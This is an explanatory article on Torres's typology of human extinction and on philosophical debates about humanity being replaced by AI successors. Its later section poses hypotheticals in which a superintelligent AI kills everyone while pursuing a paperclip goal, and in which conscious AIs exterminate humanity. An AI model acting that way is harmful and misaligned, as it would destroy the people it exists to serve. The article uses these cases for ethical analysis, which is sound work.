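# Émile P. Torres's typology of human extinction

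## Where the typology comes from and what it is for

Émile P. Torres's typology of human extinction classifies the outcomes people may mean when they speak of humanity dying out. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas, distinguishes at least six: demographic, phyletic, terminal, final, normative and premature extinction. The typology appears in chapter 7 of Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024), which covers first the history of the idea and then its ethics.

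The typology addresses a practical problem. Two people can both say that humanity must avoid extinction and want opposite futures. One wants the species *Homo sapiens* to survive, while the other would accept its disappearance, or even help bring it about, if something better took over. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, an article for doctors, Torres (2025) calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" "meaningless without further details about what one means by this term". That is slightly overstated, since a listener can infer that the speaker opposes a war that kills everybody and leaves nothing behind. But the listener can't infer what the speaker thinks of futures in which humans disappear and something else remains, and much of the argument about advanced AI concerns such futures.

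The difficulty of deciding what must last for humanity to survive also arises without AI. In about 2021, Torres invited philosophers to take a survey of some 50 questions on whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral. The invitation, Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, led to a dispute about heaven. One reader objected that humanity need not end at all if one of the Abrahamic religions is true. Another answered that eternal life is about as unhuman as anything imaginable, so Christian doctrine might itself imply that humanity will end. Torres replied that on the standard Christian account, people remain fundamentally human even in their new glorified bodies.

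### Torres and the book

For roughly the first decade of their career, Torres identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time; the other two terms come up below.) They then left these movements and became one of the best-known critics of all three. The typology therefore comes from someone who has taken a side in the debate. This doesn't make its distinctions wrong, and readers who favour posthumanity can use them as well as Torres can. But it does affect which of the six kinds of extinction Torres emphasises for a general audience.

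Torres's *Human Extinction* grew from a doctoral thesis of the same title at Leibniz University Hannover. Routledge published the hardback on 14 July 2023 but gave it a copyright date of 2024, so it is cited under both years, including in Torres's own articles. A paperback followed in June 2025.

Part 1, "Existential Moods", covers the history of the idea of human extinction. According to Torres, almost everyone thought human extinction impossible for most of Western history. One reason was the Great Chain of Being, a view of nature as a complete and eternal series of creatures that mirrored God's perfection, so no link could go missing. The other was Christianity, which gave humanity a role in God's plan that it could not fulfil if it died out. The French naturalist Georges Cuvier and others refuted the Great Chain in the early 1800s by showing that species do die out, and Christianity lost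 influence among educated people later in the century. According to a 2023 Salon essay on this history, the idea of human extinction developed in abrupt shifts from the mid-19th century, each bringing a new sense of how exposed humanity is. One of the book's chapters is titled "The Invention of Omnicide", after a word that the critic Kenneth Tynan proposed in 1959 for the murder of everybody.

In *La dictadura del futuro* (2026), the Barcelona philosopher Rubén Mantella contrasts extinction with religious apocalypse, which was a provisional end because humanity stopped existing on Earth but continued elsewhere. Mantella points out that "extinction" is a naturalistic and Darwinian word for a disappearance that is total and not inevitable. Torres starts from this modern idea and asks which parts of it a speaker needs.

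Part 2 of *Human Extinction* (2023), "Existential Ethics", begins with chapter 7, "What Is Human Extinction?", before turning to what philosophers have said about whether extinction would be bad. The order makes sense, because judging an outcome requires knowing which outcome is meant. According to the publisher's summary, Torres holds that extinction would be very bad under most circumstances, although the outcome might on balance be good. That view is coherent only if one separates the process of dying out, which Torres calls Going Extinct, from the state that follows, Being Extinct.

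### What biology already distinguished

Biologists distinguished kinds of extinction long before Torres did. In the simplest kind, a species dies out and leaves no descendants, as happened with the dodo. In pseudoextinction, also called phyletic extinction, a species disappears by evolving into one or more daughter species, so its line of descent continues. Pseudoextinction is hard to establish because biologists have to trace that descent, and very old fossils typically contain no genetic material. For this reason, no one can say whether *Hyracotherium*, an early relative of the horse that is sometimes cited as an example, was the ancestor of today's horses, zebras and donkeys or a cousin whose line ended.

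Lazarus taxa are species that biologists believed extinct but that later reappear. A famous example is the coelacanth, a fish that scientists knew only from fossils until 1938, when a living specimen turned up off South Africa. Its lineage had survived despite the gap in the fossil record.

Some human futures fit these categories well enough. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes people who edit their genes until, within a generation or two, a new species exists, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. A biologist could call that pseudoextinction. Torres also mentions that the new species might keep some *Homo sapiens* in pens or as pets, which would fit the conservation category "extinct in the wild".

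Biological categories of extinction don't fit well when machines replace their makers. If engineers built a population of intelligent machines and *Homo sapiens* then dwindled until no one was left, the machines would have no human genes or parents. They would be, in Torres's phrase, "a distinct lineage". A biologist would class this as ordinary extinction, perhaps caused by a superior competitor, and would put it in the same category as an asteroid strike that killed every human but spared the beetles. Someone who regards the machines as humanity's heirs would see the two outcomes as very different. Biologists never needed a category for successors that a species builds, because no earlier species could build its own replacement. They also had no reason to ask whether the successors are conscious, or whether the old species had finished what it set out to do, and the typology includes kinds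 of extinction that depend on each of those questions. The Lazarus label doesn't cover a real disappearance either. If humans died out and somebody later recreated them from stored cells, the gap would be in the existence of the species rather than in the fossil record.

### The vocabulary of replacement

A successor is whatever comes after *Homo sapiens* and takes its place. Torres uses the word very broadly and without implying praise. In the Salon article, an AI that kills everyone by accident counts as humanity's successor simply because it remains after humans are gone.

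A posthuman is a being that came from humans, by alteration or design, and differs from them enough to count as a new kind. The category has no sharp boundary. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* describes two digital routes to replacement. People might upload their minds to computers, which the article rejects as impossible because a self cannot be duplicated, or engineers might create autonomous AIs "entirely separate from us". An uploaded mind, if there could be one, would be a posthuman by any definition, but it is doubtful whether a separate AI would be. Torres (2025), in *Call for Abstracts*, an invitation to contribute to a journal issue, treats such an AI as a form of posthuman. Many futurists also define humanity to include its successors, so for them, as Torres admits, posthumans are also humans.

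Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change human nature, in the hope of producing posthumans. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article critical of Torres, gives indefinitely long lives and new senses such as echolocation as examples of such changes. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), longtermists stress the moral value that would be lost if extinction cut off humanity's long future.

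Longtermists also speak of existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Such an event need not cause extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Torres quotes, suggests that permanently preventing any transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". *Homo sapiens* might be alive and well in that world. The two ideas are easy to conflate, as Torres does in the article for doctors, which gives 16% to 30% as a range of estimates for human extinction this century and cites Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) among the sources. Ord's figure of one in six covers all existential catastrophes, including those that people survive.

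Artificial superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. Writers on extinction usually discuss it as something that might kill humanity, succeed it, or both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person in all areas, although these writers often don't distinguish clearly between the two terms.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They regard the seven as one bundle of overlapping movements, whose members look forward to re-engineering humanity and spreading through space. Critics doubt that the movements are so unified, and Asterisk introduced its article on the label by asking whether it is at all informative. The typology doesn't depend on the acronym, because its six kinds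 of extinction would still be distinct even if the seven movements were unrelated.

### How the six kinds reached print

Torres developed the terms over several years, and the meaning of at least one changed. In the comments under the Daily Nous post, Torres used two names, "terminal" and "phyletic", and defined terminal extinction by three conditions: the population falls to zero, it stays there for ever, and humanity leaves no successors. By 2023 Torres had moved the condition about successors from terminal extinction to final extinction, so "terminal" in the older text means what "final" means now.

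An essay in the magazine Aeon had given the count of "at least six" by early 2023, though it named only final extinction. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns quotes that essay's remark that the words in "human extinction" have many "equally legitimate" definitions, then examines the senses of "humanity", while Torres examines those of "extinction". The two approaches can describe the same facts. If machines replace *Homo sapiens*, one can say that humanity has undergone one kind of extinction and escaped another, or that humanity in the narrow sense is gone while humanity in a broader sense survives. Torres uses both ways of talking.

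The Salon article of 11 June 2023 reached a wider public. Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had released a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Torres replied that some signatories might not mean by "extinction" what most readers do, and introduced three of the six kinds (terminal, final and normative) to make this point. The book came out a month later. In October, Torres went through the same three kinds and added premature extinction in a conversation with the sociologist Steve Fuller for the FUTURES Podcast episode *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*.

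After that, Torres's popular articles presented less of the typology. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, from June 2025, Torres again counts six types but says that only terminal and final extinction are relevant. The article for doctors, published two months later, uses none of the six names and only contrasts the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* with the disappearance of humanity in the broader sense. A more technical paper by Torres, "On the Extinction of Humanity", was in press at the philosophy journal *Synthese* that same year.

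The typology shrank to two kinds, "terminal" and "final" extinction, as Torres's target changed. By April 2024, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres was writing chiefly about people who welcome replacement, rather than the pessimists and radical environmentalists who want no creatures like us to exist. The journal issue for which Torres sought abstracts in October 2025 has the same theme, the view that AGI or some other posthuman ought to take over from our species. Two kinds are enough to state that disagreement, since it is about whether the end of *Homo sapiens* is acceptable when a successor exists. But a writer with only these two terms cannot distinguish a successor that feels something from one that feels nothing, and many of the people Torres is criticising care a great deal about that difference.

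Other writers choose different pairs. Mantella finds the full scheme very complex and keeps only phyletic and normative extinction. He chooses these two because he suspects that most people in the West would happily stop belonging to the species if they could still feel, think, speak and judge. None of these shorter pieces selects demographic extinction.

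## Telling the six kinds of extinction apart

Placing a scenario among Torres's six kinds of extinction requires answering seven questions, and the answer to the first affects all the others. Torres defines terminal, final and normative extinction in the Salon article. The definitions of demographic, phyletic and premature extinction here are reconstructed from their names, biological usage and Torres's remarks on related cases, so chapter 7 of *Human Extinction* may word them differently.

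### Who counts as human?

On the narrow definition, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens* and nothing else. Critics of longtermism aren't the only people who use it: the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of the species. Broad definitions add other beings. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes two of them. For Nick Bostrom, humanity is "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", even non-biological ones. (A being's moral status is, roughly, how much its interests count.)

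Bostrom's definition requires intelligence and an origin on Earth but no connection with human beings, so if octopuses built a civilisation ten million years from now, they would count as humanity. Greaves and MacAskill's definition excludes the octopuses because they aren't descended from humans. It also excludes an intelligent machine whose interests have no moral weight, which Bostrom's includes. Toby Ord uses moral agency instead, and would include any new kinds of beings that humans give rise to and that can respond to moral reasons.

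The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks the narrow definition requires too little and the broad ones leave out something important. In *‘Humanity’* she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and uses hypothetical cases to argue for this definition. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, everybody lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in each case, but she expects most people to feel that humanity is over.

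That explains why reason, culture and flourishing matter, but not why bodies do. Finneron-Burns imagines people uploading their minds to machines that keep making discoveries and enjoying leisure. If only abilities and flourishing mattered, humanity would continue in those machines even with no humans left. To resist this conclusion, she uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the music makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but humans may care that their own kind writes it. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction.

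Her three cases suggest only that some futures with humans in them would be as bad as extinction, which one can accept without calling them extinction. Bostrom takes this position. He counts a small population eking out a miserable existence as an existential catastrophe, although intelligent life goes on. Her definition also has an odd result in Hell on Earth, where humanity would go extinct under the tyrant, with billions of humans still alive, and come back if somebody overthrew the regime.

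Torres and Finneron-Burns also disagree about what most people mean by "human extinction". Torres writes that most people take it to mean the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns agrees that a random person would probably begin by equating humanity with living humans, but doubts that most would stick to this when pressed. Neither offers a survey. Torres's six kinds work best with the narrow definition regardless, because it separates facts about the species from what people value in it. "Human" has that sense in the remaining questions.

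### Has the number of humans reached zero?

Under Torres's minimal definition, humanity is extinct if instances of it existed at some time T1 and none exist at some later time T2. The definition doesn't require the absence to last, and it doesn't specify the cause or what remains. Combined with the narrow definition of humanity, it gives demographic extinction, in which the human population falls to zero.

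Demographic extinction requires the population to fall to zero, so it hasn't happened if even two people survive. This strict condition avoids a version of the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. As Finneron-Burns points out, anyone who says that two people aren't "humanity" must then say how many are. But extinction may become inevitable long before the population reaches zero. Below the minimum viable population, a species has too little genetic diversity to persist. Torres gives a range for humans of 150 to 40,000 people, so a thousand survivors might have no long-term future, even if demographic extinction was still generations away.

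### Did the species die out or turn into another?

Phyletic extinction is the biologists' pseudoextinction, in which one species evolves into another. Nobody has to die early or childless for it to happen.

Phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears by evolving into another species, is hard to date. Children belong to the same species as their parents, but after enough generations the descendants may be a different species from their distant ancestors. Bostrom mentions the ability to interbreed with present-day humans as one criterion, but that ability would fade gradually, and nobody could test it once present-day humans were gone. Even a biologist with a skeleton from every generation would have to draw the line by convention. If the change were slow, two careful people could disagree by thousands of years about when *Homo sapiens* ended without either being mistaken. Rapid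 genetic engineering might produce a sharper break.

Finneron-Burns presumes that scholars of existential risk wouldn't see anything very bad in phyletic extinction, because evolution would probably give the new species higher capacities than the old one. This is too optimistic. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and her own paper cites a scenario of Bostrom's in which humans evolve to be extremely numerous but unintelligent. The term "phyletic" describes only how a species ended, so its successors could have higher or lower capacities.

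### Is the loss permanent?

Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Bostrom had earlier used "terminal" as a grade of severity. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that in his scheme it means "causing death or permanently and drastically reducing quality of life". Unlike terminal extinction in Torres's sense, an event that is terminal in Bostrom's sense can leave survivors.

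Whether an extinction is permanent also depends on what would count as humanity's return. Humans grown from stored cells would be the same species, because they would have human genes and, through those cells, human ancestors. If some other ape evolved into a creature that looked and thought like a human, most biologists would call it a new species, since they classify by descent. *Homo sapiens* would still be terminally extinct, though many people might feel that something like humanity was back.

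### Are there successors?

Final extinction is terminal extinction in which humanity also leaves no successors. Torres's definition requires successors to "take our place." If coming after humans were enough, bacteria and beetles would count as successors, and final extinction would be almost impossible.

Successors who don't last are a harder case. Suppose posthumans outlive the last *Homo sapiens* by a century and then die out. On a broad definition, humanity becomes extinct when the posthumans do. On the narrow definition, *Homo sapiens* had already undergone terminal extinction a hundred years earlier, but that extinction wasn't final because the species left successors. The death of the last posthuman then falls under none of the six kinds, even though neither humans nor successors remain after it. The simplest repair would be to count an extinction as final as long as no successors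 remain in the end.

### Do the successors have what they ought to have?

Normative extinction occurs if humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's main example is consciousness. Torres asks readers to imagine a world exactly like this one, except that the people who write poetry and root for their sports teams feel nothing. Anyone who thinks value requires somebody to experience it will consider that world no more valuable than an empty one.

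Whether normative extinction has happened depends on what the person using the term thinks our successors ought to be like. Two people can agree on every fact about the successors and still disagree, because one requires only consciousness and the other also requires kindness or a sense of humour. Someone with no requirements would never count a replacement as normative extinction, while someone who accepts only *Homo sapiens* would count every one.

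Mantella uses "normative extinction" more broadly, for the end of one or more properties that people consider normatively relevant, whether or not the species survives. His example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* lives on but "humanity" has died. He adds that if the effects of climate change keep getting worse, people in a much nearer future may live in a way that we wouldn't recognise as fully human, even if an anthropologist could identify their skeletons as human. Mantella also broadens "phyletic" to cover any end of the species, including one that leaves only an artificial successor. Under his definitions, either kind of extinction can occur without the other, whereas normative extinction in Torres's sense can't happen to surviving humans because it requires successors.

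The film is a good test of the definitions. Its humans are mute and live like animals, while the apes talk, hold trials and dig up fossils. Under Torres's scheme, no kind of extinction has occurred, because members of *Homo sapiens* are alive. Under Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity has ended because the humans lack reason and culture, which is close to Mantella's verdict. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity survives because the apes are intelligent and come from Earth. Mantella has identified a loss that most people would mind very much. But Torres's narrower usage seems better here, because calling it extinction when the planet is full of living people is likely to mislead.

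### Did the end come too soon?

Premature extinction is the end of humanity before it has reached some stated goal or stage. As with normative extinction, whoever uses the term has to supply the standard. Torres suggests a complete scientific theory of the universe as one possible goal, and quotes the writer I. F. Clarke, who in 1971 listed world peace and universal prosperity among the things humanity had yet to achieve. According to Mantella, Torres would think it a pity if humanity died out before completing the scientific theory, but treats this as a non-moral preference.

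Whether an extinction is premature depends a good deal on the form of the goal. If physicists completed their theory in the year 3000, an extinction in 3001 wouldn't be premature by that measure, however many people it killed. A goal such as continued moral progress has no last step, so every extinction is premature by that measure and the label doesn't distinguish one from another. It also matters who is supposed to reach the goal. If humanity's successors finish the theory, that satisfies someone who only wanted it finished, but not someone who wanted humans to finish it.

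### How the kinds fit together

Every final extinction is also terminal, and every terminal extinction is also demographic. The reverse is not true in either case, since humans might return after a demographic extinction, and a terminal extinction might leave successors. Phyletic and normative extinction both require a successor, so neither can be final. Premature extinction can accompany any of the other five.

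| Kind | No *Homo sapiens* left | Forever | Successors | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic (reconstructed) | Yes | Either | Either | None |
| Phyletic (reconstructed) | Yes | Normally | Yes | The species evolved into its successor |
| Terminal | Yes | Yes | Either | None |
| Final | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Normative | Yes | Yes, in Torres's examples | Yes | The successors lack something they ought to have |
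| Premature (reconstructed) | Yes | Either | Either | Humanity had not reached a stated goal |

The kinds therefore overlap, and one scenario can fall under five of them. If humans evolved into creatures without feelings before finishing their science, and humans never reappeared, that would be every kind of extinction except final extinction.

The same relations translate the broad definitions into Torres's terms. Greaves and MacAskill use "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* together with any descendants of comparable moral status. Humanity in that sense is gone for good only if *Homo sapiens* has disappeared forever and no such descendants remain. If there are no successors at all, this is final extinction. If there are successors, but they are not descended from *Homo sapiens* or lack comparable moral status, someone who requires both of successors would call it normative extinction.

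### A population that shrinks by a quarter

If each generation is three quarters the size of the last, a world of 8 billion people will have a population of 8 billion × 0.75ⁿ after *n* generations. This decline corresponds to roughly 1.6 children per woman, where about 2.1 would keep the population steady. The population falls to about 450 million after ten generations and below one person after 80 generations, or 2,400 years at 30 years each.

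The real end would probably come sooner. The population would fall below 40,000, the upper estimate of the minimum viable size, after 43 generations (about 1,300 years), and below 150, the lower estimate, after 62 (about 1,900 years). But the constant ratio is artificial, because groups with larger families would make up a growing share of the population and might stop the decline. The process is also slow compared with a complete end to births. If births had stopped in 2024, according to *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025), *Homo sapiens* would be extinct in 2134, or around 2089 if society collapsed.

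If machines raise stored embryos five centuries after the last person dies, demographic extinction has occurred but terminal extinction has not. Someone who counts frozen embryos as members of the species would deny that even demographic extinction has occurred, since by that count the population never reached zero. Finneron-Burns's definition raises a different doubt. She discusses philosopher Johann Frick's case in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks that the human species survives there but that much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. The children raised from stored embryos would be in a similar position unless the machines taught them about earlier generations.

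If nobody returns and nothing takes humanity's place, the extinction is final, and so also terminal and demographic. But for the first five centuries this world would look exactly like the previous one, with no people on Earth and the freezer still full. An observer during that time could establish only demographic extinction. To confirm that humanity was gone forever, the observer, who could not be human, would have to wait until every means of return had gone. The dodo presents a milder form of the same problem, since its extinction is terminal only if nobody ever recreates it.

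In a third version, some families alter their children's genes while the population is shrinking, and their descendants are numerous when the last unaltered human dies. This is demographic and terminal extinction but not final extinction. It is also phyletic if one regards the altered line as what the species became, although the unaltered families died out. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, there may have been no extinction. Two people could agree on who was alive in 2400 and still count either zero humans or 3 billion, depending on how they defined "human". To decide whether the extinction was normative, they would have to know what the alterations had removed and agree on whether it should have been kept.

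## Judging whether replacement by AI would be a catastrophe

Four imaginary futures help separate the questions in arguments about AI replacing humanity. In each, *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently.

- **Paperclips:** Engineers give a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It feels nothing, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use.
- **Conquest:** Conscious AIs with rich and happy lives kill everyone and go on living those lives.
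- **Bequest:** People freely stop having children, and the last of them leave the world to conscious, happy AIs.
- **Empty World:** People freely stop having children and leave nothing that could take their place.

### Which kind of extinction each one is

All four scenarios are terminal extinctions, but only Empty World is also final, meaning that humanity leaves no successor. Torres classes Paperclips as terminal and normative but not final, because the AI that kills everyone still exists afterwards and is therefore a successor. Torres calls this "a technological case of parricide". The extinction is normative because a successor that only makes paperclips lacks whatever would give the rest of history any value.

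The paperclip AI arguably takes our place as well as outlasting us, because it controls the planet and uses its resources for a purpose, as humans did. An engineered virus that outlasted us in a laboratory freezer would not take our place, so an extinction it caused would be final.

Whether an outcome counts as normative extinction depends on the standard one applies. If the AI enjoyed making every paperclip, someone who asks only that successors be conscious and happy couldn't call the outcome normative extinction, though most people would still think the world had been wasted. The AIs in Conquest are conscious and happy, but they have murdered 8 billion people, so anyone who thinks our successors ought to be decent will count that as normative extinction too. On the broad definition used by Greaves and MacAskill, Conquest might not be human extinction, provided the AIs count as our descendants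 and have comparable moral status. Torres says such an event would be more like genocide than omnicide.

### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

To judge these futures, Torres separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. A person can dread the pain of dying but not mind the thought of no longer existing. Torres doubts that a superintelligence will kill everyone, and uses the scenario only to show where moral views diverge.

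Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad insofar as it makes people suffer or die early against their will. Torres distinguishes three positions by what they add to this. Equivalence theorists add nothing, because they think extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. Further-loss theorists think Being Extinct is bad too, because something of value is lost with humanity. One of them, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, saw nothing wrong with celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them oppose killing anybody. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children.

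Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. The horizontal axis shows the share of humanity that has died, and the vertical axis shows how bad things are. The line rises steadily until deaths reach 100%. Then it levels off for equivalence theorists, jumps for further-loss theorists and falls for pro-extinctionists. For someone who thinks the lost future is enormous, the jump might be miles high if the rise from the deaths were a few inches.

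The graph fits Paperclips well. It would need redrawing for Empty World, because nobody dies early and the line stays at zero until the last person is gone. It also cannot show successors, who might fill some or all of the gap that produces the jump.

### How most people answer Parfit's question

The idea of a jump comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only the war that kills everyone rules out all future people. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% was greater.

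Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 people in Britain. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from the first outcome to the second or from the second to the third was greater. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. If anything, this should have favoured Parfit's answer, because the last step then covers a fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth.

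Only 50 of the 213 people who gave the expected ranking in the basic version agreed with Parfit. Other participants saw altered versions, and the team repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | Britain: last step greater | US: last step greater |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
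| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The rise in the American sterilisation version was not statistically significant. Of 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 agreed with Parfit in the basic version.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term, and suggest that more reflection might lead them to agree with Parfit. Alternatively, most people may have no settled view about Being Extinct, since a few sentences about a happy future turned a small minority into a large majority. Either way, we can learn little from the results about Conquest or Bequest, because extinction in the experiment left no successors. In the utopia version, all human knowledge and culture would also be lost for ever, which AI heirs might prevent.

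More recent surveys suggest that few people hold a pure equivalence view. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66–70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, while 6–9% thought it would be good and the rest chose neither. On average, participants thought even a painless extinction would be bad, though less bad than a painful one. This is compatible with the 2019 results, since a person can think Being Extinct is bad and still think the deaths are worse.

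### What successors do to the sums

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth. He assumed that humanity lasts another 10 million years, that lifetimes average 100 years and that the population stays constant. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, so his total implies a population of 5 billion. Torres sets this figure against the roughly 8 billion people alive now:

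500,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 62,500

If one missing future life is as bad as one death, the lost future in Paperclips is 62,500 times as bad as the killing. Even someone who thinks a missing life is only a thousandth as bad as a death would find the lost future more than 60 times as bad. An equivalence theorist gives missing lives no weight, so the size of Sagan's figure is irrelevant to them.

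If the AIs in Conquest and Bequest live 500 trillion lives as good as the human ones would have been, and their lives count equally, there is no further loss. The only loss left is the 8 billion deaths in Conquest. But the same arithmetic has an ugly consequence. If the AIs' future contains just 0.0016% more good lives than humanity's would have, the extra 8 billion lives offset the deaths, and Conquest is as good as human survival. With any larger surplus, the slaughter counts as an improvement.

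A further-loss theorist can avoid this conclusion by holding that killing people is wrong even when it increases the total, or by denying that successors make up for everything. Successors could make up for some of the further losses Torres lists much more easily than others. AIs could complete a scientific theory of the universe, and AIs that act for moral reasons could keep morality in existence. AIs could also remember the dead, which would prevent what the philosopher Günther Anders called a "second death", when nobody is left who knows that past people ever lived. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler includes warm family celebrations and intimate friendship among the things that would disappear, and it is much less clear that a machine could continue those on our behalf.

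Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. In Conquest, others also survive the people who die, so anyone who still thinks the future is lost must believe that those others have to be human.

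Some philosophers think that humanity matters in itself, apart from the welfare of future people. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against them by imagining a series of possible futures. In the first, every life is barely worth living, and each later future changes one life, until every life is barely not worth living. Anyone who gives humanity extra value must either rate some future in which bad lives outweigh good ones above extinction or set an arbitrary limit on when the extra value applies. This is a real problem for their view, but perhaps an acceptable one, since plenty of people would want their family or culture to continue through a period that was slightly worse than nothing for those living in it. But if Fanciullo is right that only welfare matters, it is hard to explain why the welfare has to be human.

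The table gives the verdicts. For pro-extinctionism it uses the pessimist version, on which existence contains too much suffering to be worth continuing.

| Case | Kind | Equivalence | Further loss, if AI lives count | Further loss, if only humans count | Pessimist pro-extinctionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Terminal, normative | Very bad | Far worse than the deaths alone | Far worse than the deaths alone | Terrible process, better result |
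| Conquest | Terminal; normative on some standards | Very bad | 8 billion deaths, perhaps outweighed | Far worse than the deaths alone | Terrible process; result depends on how much the AIs suffer |
| Bequest | Terminal | Not bad | Not bad, perhaps good | Very bad | Depends on how much the AIs suffer |
| Empty World | Terminal, final | Not bad | Very bad | Very bad | Better than continuing |

The verdict that Conquest is "very bad" depends on the assumption that death harms the person who dies. Equivalence theorists who follow Epicurus in denying this might see nothing wrong with Conquest if the AIs killed everyone instantly and without warning.

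### Shiller's argument for replacement

Bequest has a defender. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
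2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty, so artificial lives can be much better than ours.
3. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make future generations far better off, we should make it, even if different individuals would exist as a result.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could do more good supporting artificial creatures.
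5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, through each generation being smaller than the last or choosing artificial offspring.
6. So we should replace ourselves.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, so the argument does not support Conquest. Shiller concludes only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, which may fall short of an obligation, and people would remain free to have children. Some would rather improve human beings, but Shiller replies that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. And if struggle and imperfection make lives better, designers can include the right amount.

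The claim that finite resources force a choice between humans and AIs holds only if both need the same resources. Torres notes that digital beings could tolerate conditions in space that biological ones can't, and Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Humans could keep the planet while AIs used almost everything else. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would reply that Earth could hold more AIs too. But maximising goes well beyond Shiller's principle, which concerns great improvements that require little sacrifice. Shiller allows that a token number of humans might stay for the sake of diversity. In that case *Homo sapiens* would survive, and none of Torres's six kinds of extinction would have occurred.

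A critic might also object that we wrong nobody by failing to create AIs, but Shiller's argument doesn't require merely possible AIs to have a claim on us. Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for our own gain, even though our choice affects which people are born, and those who suffer would not otherwise have existed. If that is wrong, we must have some reason to prefer a future whose inhabitants are better off, whoever they are. Shiller argues that this reason should apply to improving the future as well as to not spoiling it. A critic could reply that we owe duties only to particular individuals, but then it is difficult to explain why the warming is wrong. A better reply is that we must avoid leaving our successors bad lives but needn't give them the best lives possible. Shiller finds no principled line between the two, though people often draw one when they decide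 to have children who they expect will be happy enough, even if not as happy as possible.

That leaves attachment to our own species, which Shiller compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Handfield, in *A good exit*, takes it more seriously. Extinction will come eventually, and he thinks the strongest reasons to delay it are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Much of what people work on needs someone to carry it on after them, and learning that nobody will might feel like learning that one can't have the children one had planned for. A benevolent outsider would want those projects to succeed too, so these reasons aren't simply prejudice.

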